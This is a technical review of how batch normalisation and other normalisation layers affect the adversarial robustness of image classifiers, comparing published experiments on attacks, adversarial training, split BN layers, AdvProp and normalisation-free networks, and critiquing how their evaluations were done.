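$$\mu_B=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}x_i,\qquad \sigma_B^2=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\mu_B)^2,\qquad y_i=\gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+c}}+\beta .$$

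The small constant $c$ prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$ for each channel, so it can set a different mean and spread if that lowers the loss.

Suppose a channel has only the four values 1, 3, 5 and 7 in a batch. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$ the first value becomes −1.34. If the last value were 15 instead of 7, the mean would be 6 and the standard deviation 5.39, and the first value would become −0.93. During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch.

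At inference, BN normally replaces these batch statistics with running statistics, which are moving averages stored during training:

$$\hat\mu\leftarrow(1-\tau)\hat\mu+\tau\mu_B,\qquad \hat\sigma^2\leftarrow(1-\tau)\hat\sigma^2+\tau\sigma_B^2 .$$

The layer then reduces to

$$y=ax+b,\qquad a=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2+c}},\qquad b=\beta-a\hat\mu ,$$

which is a fixed rescaling plus an offset. An image now gets the same output whatever else is in the batch.

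Other normalisation layers use the same formula but average over different numbers, as Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025) set out in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*. The last column below gives an example with 32 images, 64 channels and 16 × 16 positions, and eight channels in each group for group normalisation:

| Layer | Each mean covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | One channel, all images and positions | 64 means of 8,192 numbers |
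| Layer normalisation | One image, all channels and positions | 32 means of 16,384 numbers |
| Instance normalisation | One image and one channel, all positions | 2,048 means of 256 numbers |
| Group normalisation | One image and a group of channels, all positions | 256 means of 2,048 numbers |

Layer, instance and group normalisation never mix images, so they work the same way in training and at inference and need no running statistics.

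Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation (BN) in 2015 to speed up training. They argued that each layer has to keep adapting as the layers before it change, a problem they called internal covariate shift. This shift occurs inside the network during training, unlike covariate shift in the input images. In 2018, Santurkar and colleagues argued that BN helps instead by smoothing the loss, so that gradients change less from one training step to the next. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, cite later work that defends the original explanation, and see no consensus. The smoothing also has limits, since Yang and colleagues proved that stacking many BN layers makes gradients grow exponentially with depth.

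### The same networks with and without BN

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) compared networks with and without BN after ordinary training. Most were versions of VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers that predates BN and can work without it. They also tested a WideResNet with Fixup, an initialisation that let them remove all but one of its BN layers.

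The attack was PGD with 20 steps. Converted to the usual pixel scale, the $\ell_\infty$ budgets were roughly 4/255 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and less than 1/255 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures below are top-5 accuracies, meaning an image counts as correct if its label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Test set and network | BN layers | Clean | Random noise | PGD |
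|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | None | 92.6% | 83.6% | 27.1% |
| SVHN, VGG8 | Yes | 94.5% | 78.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | None | 87.9% | 79% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | Yes | 88.7% | 73% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | One | 94.6% | 69% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | All | 95.9% | 58% | 14.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | None | 90.4% | 60.7% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | Yes | 91.5% | 65.4% | 22.0% |

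BN lowered accuracy under PGD in every comparison. Across four depths of VGG on ImageNet, top-5 accuracy fell by 8.5 to 11.0 points and top-1 accuracy by 2.4 to 4.2 points. The effect was less consistent under random noise, where three of the four ImageNet networks were more accurate with BN.

The results on common corruptions were also mixed. BN raised the error by only 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points on average across 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10. Most of this increase came from noise. All three networks that Galloway and colleagues tested did worse with BN on every type of noise at every severity, and VGG13's accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 64.5% to 43.6%. Under changes in contrast, BN lowered VGG8's accuracy by 4.4 points but raised the WideResNet's by 4.9. Galloway and colleagues suggest that BN encourages networks to rely on fine texture, which noise destroys and many other corruptions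 leave intact.

Adding a single BN layer to a small fully connected network for handwritten digits left clean accuracy at about 98% but cut accuracy under an iterative attack from 66.7% to 22.9%. On digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised accuracy under attack from 8.6% to 66.2% with BN and from 53.2% to 87.9% without it. Ioffe and Szegedy had suggested that designers could reduce such penalties when using BN, but doing so would make a network less robust.

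Galloway and colleagues state that their tests are "not intended as a formal security evaluation". The main risk in comparing networks with and without BN is that the attack works properly on one kind and fails on the other. Doubling the number of attack steps on a VGG16 with BN lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points, which is reassuring. Galloway and colleagues also ran transfer attacks on ImageNet to check for gradient masking. Perturbations made on a VGG11 without BN reduced the accuracy of the version with BN to 42.4%, while perturbations made on the version with BN reduced the accuracy of the one without to 58.8%. They took this as support for their main result.

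But that comparison changes the source of the attack as well as its target. Perturbations from the VGG11 without BN reduced accuracy to 37.8% on the VGG13 without BN and 42.9% on the VGG13 with it. Perturbations from the VGG11 with BN reduced accuracy to 58.2% and 45.0%, respectively. Each source therefore did more damage to the VGG13 with the same BN setting. Averaged over the two sources, VGG16 and VGG19 targets had almost the same accuracy with and without BN, so the transfer attacks are weak evidence of which kind is more vulnerable. The attacks with full access are better evidence against gradient masking, since they reduced the accuracy of both versions of VGG11 to nearly zero.

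Benz and colleagues found that networks without BN produce perturbations that transfer better, which likely explains the difference between the sources. On ImageNet, perturbations from a ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 34.2% of the time when the ResNet-50 had BN and 72.1% of the time when it did not. An attacker who has to use a substitute network should therefore have more success with one without BN.

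Removing BN is not a defence in itself. Ordinary networks have close to zero robust accuracy at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and the table shows differences because it uses smaller budgets.

### Greater reliance on non-robust features

Benz and colleagues confirmed the loss of robustness on other networks. On ImageNet, BN raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 71.6% to 76.5% but cut its accuracy under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25 from 28.0% to 19.5%. They propose that BN makes a network depend more on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

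They then trained a ResNet-18 on images whose labels matched only the perturbations added to them, as in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. With BN, the network began to learn after about 25 passes through the data, but without BN it never did better than guessing.

In another dataset, the visible content of each image pointed to one class and the perturbation to a different one. The network with BN first learned to classify images by their visible content, reaching about 80% accuracy on that measure within a few passes through the data. This accuracy then fell sharply as the network learned to follow the perturbations instead. The network without BN followed the visible content throughout training.

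These results fit the proposal, but they could also arise because networks without BN learn more slowly. BN generally makes training easier, and Benz and colleagues kept the other training settings the same with and without it. A network without BN might learn the non-robust features too, given more time or a different learning rate.

One further result suggests that easier training is not the whole explanation. They measured how similar the gradient of the loss is at an image $x$ and at a nearby point $x+\nu$, where $\nu$ is small random noise:

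$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_x\ell(x)\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x+\nu)}{\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x+\nu)\|}\right] .$$

A value near 1 means the gradient hardly changes direction, and training networks to keep the value high made them more robust. A ResNet with BN had a lower value than one with the Fixup initialisation, although their clean accuracies were nearly equal. However, the measure describes the shape of the loss and is only indirect evidence of which features a network uses.

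### Running statistics that no longer fit

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, attribute the vulnerability to batch normalisation's running statistics. These come from clean training images, but an attack changes the mean and variance of many channels, so batch normalisation subtracts the wrong mean and divides by the wrong standard deviation.

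To test this, they replaced the running statistics at inference with the statistics of the attacked batch, using 128 images at a time and leaving all the weights unchanged:

| Test set | Clean, running | Clean, batch | PGD, running | PGD, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 7.7% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 87.2% | 23.1% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 63.5% | 4.4% | 19.0% |

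Accuracy under attack rose in every case, even on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy fell. The gain varied by network and was only four points for a VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

The test is convincing only if the attack also used the batch statistics. Replacing the statistics produces a slightly different network, so perturbations computed with the running statistics would be transfer attacks, which are usually weaker. A strong test would perturb all 128 images together and take the gradient through their shared mean and variance.

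The other normalisation layers provide a separate check, because they have no running statistics. Benz and colleagues compared them under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25:

| Test set and network | None | Batch | Layer | Group | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG11 | 63.9% | 51.2% | 56.8% | 56.4% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 34.0% | 28.6% | 28.9% | 26.7% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 29.2% | 9.2% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
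| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 17.4% | 20.3% | 13.7% |

Every kind of normalisation made the networks less robust, and instance normalisation was usually the worst. Running statistics therefore cannot be the only cause.

Awais and colleagues report a more favourable result for layer normalisation. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 30.1% with layer normalisation, 23.8% with BN and 29.0% with no normalisation. But the network without normalisation reached only 82.9% clean accuracy, compared with 89.4% with layer normalisation, so it may be a poor baseline.

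All of these comparisons use convolutional networks. Layer normalisation is most common in transformers, where it usually averages over the features of one token (a patch of the image) at a time, so the results may not apply to them. Unlike BN, layer normalisation still divides by the spread of the current input at inference, so it magnifies an input more when its features have a small spread. This difference matters for attacks on any network. Layer normalisation is at least compatible with high robustness after adversarial training, since the Swin-L transformer that leads the RobustBench ranking for ImageNet uses it.

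### Amplification through depth

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, give a mathematical account. They study a simplified network that takes a whole batch as its input $X$, with one row for each example and one column for each feature. Each layer multiplies the batch by a weight matrix and then divides every column by its length:

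$$X^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{BN}\big(X^{(\ell-1)}W_\ell\big) .$$

There are no activation functions, and the main proof leaves out the subtraction of the mean. The weight matrices are orthogonal, which means that multiplying by them never changes the distance between two inputs. Soleymani and colleagues prove that, for any number of layers $m$, some choice of such weights makes the Lipschitz constant of the network at least

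$$C e^{\kappa m} ,$$

where $C$ and $\kappa$ are positive and do not depend on $m$. Controlling each weight matrix separately is therefore not enough to keep the whole network stable.

A network with two features shows how the growth arises. Suppose the features are nearly identical across the batch, with columns $u+\tfrac12 d$ and $u-\tfrac12 d$. Here $u$ has length 1, and $d$ is very short and at right angles to $u$. Each layer rotates the pair of features by 30 degrees and then normalises them:

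1. The rotation produces the columns $1.366u+0.183d$ and $0.366u-0.683d$.
2. Their lengths are almost exactly 1.366 and 0.366. Dividing by these gives $u+0.134d$ and $u-1.866d$.
3. The difference between the two features was $d$ and is now $2d$.

Each further layer doubles the difference again, so twenty layers can magnify it about a million times. But if $d$ is exactly zero, both features stay equal to $u$ throughout. Two batches that start a millionth apart can therefore end up far apart.

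The general proof similarly starts with a batch whose columns are almost linearly dependent and chooses weights that make them more independent at every layer. A nearby batch has columns that are exactly dependent, and neither an orthogonal matrix nor a rescaling of columns can remove this dependence. The outputs of the two batches must therefore move apart, however close the inputs were.

As stated, the theorem does not cover ordinary inference, because it relies on BN dividing by the lengths of the current batch's columns. BN with running statistics instead applies the same fixed rescaling to every input. The amplification can still occur, however. If the two features in the example are always equal in the training data, the running statistics preserve the ratio between the lengths 1.366 and 0.366, and dividing by them still doubles any difference an attacker introduces. If the features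 differ slightly in the training data, the growth stops once this natural difference becomes as large as the rest of the signal, because the stored variance then includes it.

Large amplification at inference thus requires features that are almost redundant in the training data, along with weights that exploit the redundancy. The theorem doesn't show that training produces such weights. Even when Soleymani and colleagues chose the weights to produce the effect, random pairs of nearby inputs did not separate exponentially.

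They use noise experiments to look for signs of the mechanism in trained networks. They treat each image as a matrix of pixel values, and note that most of its content lies in a few patterns of rows and columns. One kind of noise changes only the strength of patterns already in the image. The others change individual pixels, whole rows or whole columns. The first kind did much less damage than the others to a ResNet-56 with BN on CIFAR-10, when all had the same total energy before clipping to the valid pixel range.

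In tests on handwritten digits and clothing images, networks with batch normalisation often kept their accuracy under weak noise and then failed suddenly as the noise grew, while matching networks without it usually declined more gradually.

The experiments fit the theory only loosely. The theorem concerns dependence between features across a batch, but the experiments examine the structure of a single image. Row and column noise also did considerable damage, even though it barely increased the number of patterns in an image and sometimes reduced it. Random noise is a weak substitute for an attack. Depth cannot be the full explanation either, because Galloway and colleagues found that a single BN layer greatly reduced robustness.

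### Were the repairs tested with adaptive attacks?

Several researchers have tried to keep the benefits of batch normalisation while making networks less vulnerable to attack. They have mostly tested their new layers with standard attacks instead of attacks designed for those layers.

Awais and colleagues propose RobustNorm, which divides by a power of a channel's range instead of its standard deviation:

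$$y_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_B}{(\max_j x_j-\min_j x_j)^{p}} .$$

They set $p$ to 0.2. For the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, the mean is 4, the range is 6 and the divisor is $6^{0.2} \approx 1.43$, so the first value becomes $(1 - 4)/1.43 \approx -2.10$.

On CIFAR-10, RobustNorm raised the accuracy of a ResNet-38 under PGD from 20.8% to 72.3% without adversarial training. The main CIFAR-10 tests used a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. Such a large gain from changing the normalisation layer needs strong testing. The evaluation used five standard gradient attacks, and under one of them, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the same network's accuracy was only 29.2%. This attack compares class scores directly instead of using cross-entropy, so the gap could mean that PGD was following poor gradients. It also doesn't keep to PGD's fixed budget, which could explain part of the gap. Transfer attacks, attacks without gradients,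 and a PGD attack on the whole batch at once would help show how robust the network is.

RobustNorm also uses the current batch's range at inference, so the label it predicts for an image can depend on the other images in the batch. A version with a stored mean works better with small batches, but it still needs the batch's range.

Ivolgina and colleagues keep BN's formula and change how it estimates the mean and variance. Their method uses James–Stein shrinkage, a statistical technique that accepts some bias in order to reduce the total error of many estimates. It shrinks the channel means towards zero and replaces each variance $\sigma_j^2$ with

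$$\frac{n}{n+1}\sigma_j^2+kV ,$$

where $n$ is the number of values per channel and $V$ is the geometric mean of all the channel variances. The constant $k$ is at most about $4/n$.

They present a proof that shrinkage still improves the estimates under attack, but the proof assumes the attack is random noise with mean zero, independent of the image. A real attacker chooses the perturbation using the image and the network. The proof for the means also misapplies Jensen's inequality. It claims that the average of $1/\|Z\|^4$ is at most $1$ divided by the average of $\|Z\|^4$, where $Z$ is the vector of noisy observations, but the inequality runs in the opposite direction.

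In tests on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 32 and a budget of 0.03, the method raised the accuracy of a ResNet-9 under PGD from 0.1% to 27.5%. Shrinking only the means gave 19.6%, so the new variance estimate appears to add about eight points. This is surprising because the new estimate barely differs from the usual one. With 32 images and 32 × 32 positions, $n$ is 32,768, and a typical channel's variance changes by about 0.01%. Even with 512 values per channel, the change is under 1%. Only unusually small variances change much.

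Ivolgina and colleagues argue that a larger variance estimate lowers the layer's Lipschitz constant, $|\gamma|/\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}$, but the changes in the estimate are small and can have little effect on most channels. An older shrinkage method by Khoshsirat and Kambhamettu did slightly better in the same test, at 28.4%. The attacks that depended on the network were PGD and the one-step fast gradient sign method, and testing with these two cannot rule out gradient masking.

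Another approach limits BN's scale directly. At inference, BN multiplies each channel by $\gamma/\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2+c}$, and the largest of these factors in absolute value is the layer's Lipschitz constant. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) studied such limits in his thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*. When he limited the convolutional layers to keep them from stretching their input, the BN factors grew and undid part of the restriction.

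The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show how much this matters:

| Network | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with BN | 94.8% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Limited convolutions, with BN | 95.3% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Limited convolutions, without BN | 92.1% | 41.4% | 56.3% |

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that limiting how much the convolutions can stretch their input had little effect on accuracy under PGD until he also removed BN, which cost about three points of clean accuracy. Removing BN isn't always possible, since DLA, a more complex network, failed to train without it under the default settings. Limiting the BN layers separately, as earlier work had done, did little to improve robustness. He therefore proposes limiting each convolution and the BN layer after it as a pair, which lets BN rescale a channel as long as the combined stretch stays small.

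PGD and Carlini–Wagner are also standard attacks, but they test this approach more fairly than they test RobustNorm, because limiting how far a layer can stretch its input adds no dependence on the batch. PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget also uses only the signs of the gradients, so smaller gradients alone do not weaken it.

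## Which normalisation works best in adversarial training?

Designers who want robustness use adversarial training, so the behaviour of batch normalisation (BN) matters more there than after ordinary training. BN works well when the network trains only on attacked images. When the network also trains on clean images, using a single set of BN layers for both can leave it much less robust than it appears in short tests. Using separate BN layers for clean and attacked images prevents this, but researchers disagree about why.

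### The mixture problem

Training on attacked images alone costs clean accuracy, so many designers add the clean images back. The loss is then a weighted sum, usually with $\alpha=\tfrac12$:

$$\alpha\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) .$$

Attacks change the mean and variance of many channels, so each batch now contains two distributions. If a channel has mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ on clean images, and $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a^2$ on attacked ones, an equal mixture has

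$$\mu=\tfrac12(\mu_c+\mu_a),\qquad \sigma^2=\tfrac12(\sigma_c^2+\sigma_a^2)+\tfrac14(\mu_c-\mu_a)^2 .$$

Suppose the clean values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacked values have mean 1 and variance 2. An equal mixture has mean 0.5 and variance 1.75. After BN subtracts this mean and divides by the standard deviation, the clean values have mean −0.38 and standard deviation 0.76, while the attacked values have mean 0.38 and standard deviation 1.07. Neither group has the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that BN is supposed to produce. Later layers might learn to compensate, so only experiments can show how much harm this does.

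### Separate layers on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested the idea on ImageNet with ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network. They trained against 30-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. The attack was targeted, which means it pushed each image towards one wrong class, chosen at random from the 1,000. They then tested the networks with the same kind of attack, using up to 2,000 steps:

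| Training images | Normalisation | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and attacked | One set of BN layers | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| Attacked only | One set of BN layers | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Clean and attacked | Separate BN layers, attacked set in use | 64.4% | 51.8% | 40.9% | 38.3% |
| Clean and attacked | Group normalisation | 67.5% | 52.1% | 41.9% | 39.0% |

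Removing the clean images nearly doubled accuracy under the longest attack. Separate BN layers had almost the same effect without removing any images. Group normalisation, which normalises each image separately, did as well as both under attack and was more accurate than either on clean images.

The first network would have ranked highest in a ten-step test. The difference was even larger when Xie and Yuille trained with only five PGD steps. The network with shared BN layers then fell from 41.5% accuracy after ten attack steps to 0.0% after 500, while the network trained only on attacked images still had 37.5%.

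Some results don't fit the simple account of the mixture problem. If the shared statistics suited neither kind of image, clean accuracy should have suffered too, but it was within a point of the 78.9% from ordinary training. Gradually removing clean images at first lowered accuracy under the longest attack, to 15.3% with 60% of them left, and accuracy rose only when fewer remained.

Xie and Yuille found a second problem with BN, unrelated to mixing. Even when they trained on attacked images alone, the variances of individual batches had not settled to the stored running variances by the end of training, so the network behaved differently at inference than in training. Using the running statistics for the last ten epochs raised accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%. The same change added 1.3 to 3.3 points in all 12 settings they tried.

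They also report that shared BN layers remained robust to long attacks at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and cite similar results on CIFAR-10. They suggest that smaller perturbations and simpler images make the two distributions more similar.

### Are the statistics to blame?

Separate BN layers differ from shared ones in two ways. Each kind of image gets its own mean and variance, and also its own learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, tested the two separately. They trained ResNet-50 networks on clean and attacked ImageNet images, with a budget of 4/255 and untargeted attacks, which may produce any wrong class:

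| Normalisation | Mean and variance | Scale and offset | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN | Shared | Shared | Close to zero |
| BN | Separate | Separate | Above 34% |
| BN | Shared | Separate | About the same as with separate statistics |
| Layer or group | Computed per image | Shared | Close to zero |
| Layer or group | Computed per image | Separate | About the same as with separate BN |

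Separate statistics turned out to be unnecessary. Layer and group normalisation compute statistics for each image separately, yet they failed with shared scales and offsets and worked with separate ones. This is strong evidence against the original explanation that mixing images in the statistics causes the failure.

It also contradicts the earlier success of group normalisation. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger attack. An untargeted attack is stronger because it can use whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, while a random target may look nothing like the image. The length of the training attack may also matter. Their standard training attack had two steps, compared with 30 for the group-normalised ResNet-152, and in Xie and Yuille's own results, mixed training with shared BN becomes much weaker when the training attack is short.

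The separate parameters can also be outside the normalisation layers. A vision transformer processes a learned vector, called the classification token, alongside the patches of the image. Rebuffi and colleagues gave their ViT-B16 one token for clean images and another for attacked ones, and shared everything else. The second token added 768 parameters to a network with 86 million. With the clean token, accuracy on ImageNet was 83.56%, or 0.92 points higher than after ordinary training. With the token for attacked images, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 49.87%, close to that of a network with ordinary adversarial training. Separate scales and offsets in every layer-normalisation layer gave similar results. When clean and attacked images shared all the parameters, the transformer lost its robustness, as the ResNet-50 had.

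One interpretation is that a network can handle clean and attacked images with nearly the same weights if a few parameters switch it between two modes. BN layers are a convenient place for these parameters because their scales can strengthen or weaken whole channels.

### Choosing one set at inference

At inference, nobody knows whether an image has been attacked, so the designer has to decide in advance which set of normalisation layers to use. With the layers for clean images, the separately normalised ResNet-152 had 79.3% clean accuracy. With the layers for attacked images, it had 38.3% accuracy under the longest attack but only 64.4% on clean images. A system would have to pick the right set every time to achieve both 79.3% and 38.3%. A detector could try to do this, but attackers have repeatedly evaded such detectors.

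Split BN avoids the choice by keeping only the attacked set. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, use separate BN layers during training and then discard the clean ones. The remaining network classifies every image in the same way. Their training loss includes the errors on clean and attacked images and a penalty on the distance between the features of each image before and after the attack. Changing only the BN layers had these effects under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255:

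| Test set and network | Shared BN: clean / robust | Split BN: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.5% | 84.4% / 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.3% / 41.2% | 87.1% / 47.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.2% / 19.7% | 62.4% / 22.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 61.7% / 20.7% | 62.7% / 24.3% |

Both accuracies rose in all four cases, so sharing BN layers lowers accuracy on CIFAR too, although it doesn't cause the collapse seen on ImageNet. The comparison separates the scales and offsets as well as the statistics, so it doesn't show which of them matters.

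The full method, AR-AT, also restricts the penalty so that it pulls attacked features towards clean ones but not the reverse. With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, it reached 90.9% clean and 50.8% robust accuracy, compared with 84.3% and 51.8% for TRADES, so its advantage was in clean accuracy. Averaging the weights during training raised AR-AT's robust accuracy to 54.0%, but the TRADES network was trained without weight averaging.

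Waseda and colleagues also compared keeping the set of BN layers for attacked images with keeping the set for clean images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the attacked set gave 87.9% accuracy on clean images and 52.1% under 20-step PGD, while the clean set gave 92.8% and 2.0%, respectively. The two networks had identical convolutional weights, so the difference in robustness came from the BN layers alone.

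### AdvProp

AdvProp keeps the clean set, because its purpose is accuracy on ordinary and shifted images and not defence. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, use attacked images as a form of data augmentation:

1. Attack a batch of clean images, using the auxiliary BN layers.
2. Pass the clean batch through the main BN layers and the attacked batch through the auxiliary ones.
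3. Add the two losses and update all the shared weights.
4. After training, discard the auxiliary BN layers.

The convolutional layers learn from both kinds of image, and the finished network is no larger than an ordinary one. On EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, AdvProp raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points to 85.2%. The gains under distribution shift were larger. The mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell by 6.5 points to 52.9, and accuracy rose by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A and by 4.8 points on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the texture of each photograph but keeps the shapes.

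Larger networks gained more on ImageNet. The improvement was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 points for larger ones. In 2019, Xie and colleagues reached 85.5% accuracy without extra data using an even larger network, EfficientNet-B8, and outperformed a network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

The benefit extends beyond EfficientNets. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which aims to reduce the method's compute, first reproduced the original on a ResNet-50, with gains of 0.8 points on ImageNet, 6.5 on ImageNet-C, 6.0 on ImageNet-R and 4.2 on Stylized-ImageNet.

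Training on attacked images can also improve accuracy without separate BN layers. Xie and colleagues trained networks with ordinary BN on attacked images first and on clean images afterwards. This raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 by 0.3 points but lowered that of the smaller EfficientNet-B3 by 0.2. They suspect that the second stage overwrites some of what the network learned in the first.

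Averaging the two versions of the separate parameters can give a model between the two modes, much as others average a network's weights before and after fine-tuning. Rebuffi and colleagues averaged the two classification tokens of their transformer and could trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy by changing the proportions. Averaging failed when they tried it on two networks they had trained separately, one on clean images and one on attacked images.

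### Removing BN

A network without normalisation layers has no statistics to mix. NoFrost, which Haotao Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, removes BN from a ResNet-50 and standardises the weights instead. Suppose an output channel has $N$ weights $w_i$ with mean $\bar w$ and standard deviation $s$. The layer then uses

$$\hat w_i=\frac{w_i-\bar w}{s\sqrt N} .$$

The squares of the new weights add up to 1, so if the inputs to the channel are uncorrelated and have variance 1, its output also has variance 1. This keeps the signal at a steady scale from layer to layer, as BN does, but without using the other images.

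On ImageNet, NoFrost had 74.06% clean accuracy, 2.00 points below ordinary training, and 23.56% accuracy under PGD. Its baseline with BN had 59.28% clean accuracy and 13.57% under PGD. There are reasons to doubt that BN explains all of this difference of about 15 points in clean accuracy and 10 in robust accuracy, which would otherwise be a strong argument for removing it.

The baseline's clean accuracy was 16.8 points lower than with ordinary training. For Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152, training on attacked images alone lowered clean accuracy by 16.6 points, but adding clean images with shared BN layers reduced the drop to 0.9 points. The baseline's clean accuracy is thus typical of training without clean images, and much of NoFrost's advantage on clean images could come from training on them.

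The advantage under attack is also uncertain. Rebuffi and colleagues report that removing BN in this way hurts robustness against stronger attacks. Their experiments suggest that this happens because NoFrost shares every parameter between clean and attacked images. Layer and group normalisation also avoid mixing statistics, but they lost nearly all robustness when every parameter was shared.

The gap between NoFrost's 23.56% and the 39.2% that Xie and Yuille reported for BN with attacked images alone can't be attributed to normalisation, because the attacks and networks also differed. NoFrost's budget was 8/255, half as large as Xie and Yuille's, which should raise its figure. Two other differences should lower it. Ordinary PGD can aim for any wrong class, while Xie and Yuille's attack had to aim for a random one. Their network was also three times as deep, and greater depth improved robustness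 in their experiments.

An extended version of NoFrost adds further data augmentation to handle natural distribution shifts as well as attacks, and reportedly improves robustness to several shifts. Augmentation also improves robustness to many shifts in networks with BN, so this result does not show that removing BN was necessary.

### Adversarially training only the BN layers

BN layers contain very few of a network's weights, about 0.15% in a ResNet-20. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, asked how much robustness these weights can provide on their own. They took a ResNet-20 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, froze its convolutional layers, and applied adversarial training to parts of the BN layers. They also trained some networks from scratch. Their error rates under AutoAttack at 8/255, on 1,000 test images, correspond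 to these accuracies:

| What adversarial training changes | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| BN running statistics | 93.7% | 0.4% |
| BN scales and offsets | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Statistics, scales and offsets | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| The same, plus the first and last layers | 73.1% | 31.8% |
| All weights, from scratch | 82.3% | 41.6% |
| BN layers only, from scratch | 56.7% | 2.0% |

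Replacing the running statistics with those of attacked images had almost no effect on robustness, and Walter and colleagues found the same with smaller budgets. This is evidence against Awais and colleagues' view that BN makes networks vulnerable because its running statistics come from clean images. Updating the statistics, scales and offsets together gave about 70% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training, but greatly reduced clean accuracy.

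The last row shows that BN layers cannot produce robustness on their own. With random convolutional weights, the network learned to classify clean images moderately well but had almost no robustness. Ordinary training must therefore produce some features that a robust network can use. Walter and colleagues suggest that adversarial training of the BN layers switches off the most fragile features, noting that the average factor by which BN multiplies a channel fell in most layers. But the average can also fall because some factors become negative, which reverses a channel instead of switching it off.

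The result may not extend to larger images. When Xie and Yuille fine-tuned the BN layers of an ordinary ImageNet network on attacked images, its accuracy under the 2,000-step attack was 0%. Fine-tuning the BN layers of an adversarially trained network on clean images, however, raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. Convolutional layers trained on attacked images can therefore work fairly well on clean images with different BN layers, but fine-tuning the BN layers did not make convolutional layers trained on clean ImageNet images robust.

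In *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zeise and Vlaar apply adversarial training to only part of the network, or for only part of the training run, and vary how they optimise the BN layers. They conclude that these layers affect robustness far more than one would expect from their small number of weights.

### What the most robust networks use

The leading networks on RobustBench use different kinds of normalisation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they are WideResNets, whose standard design uses BN. The ImageNet leader, Swin-L, is a transformer that uses layer normalisation. Layer normalisation also works well in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Singh and colleagues found that a modified ConvNeXt was the most robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks across a range of model sizes.

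In each case the normalisation came with the architecture, so the rankings do not compare the same network with different normalisation layers. The ImageNet and CIFAR leaders also differ in size, training data and perturbation budget.

The leading CIFAR-10 network is trained with the TRADES loss, which uses clean and attacked images together, so mixing them does not rule out high robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This is consistent with Xie and Yuille's exceptions. But Waseda and colleagues found signs of the mixture problem in smaller networks trained with TRADES, so separate BN layers might still improve the largest ones.

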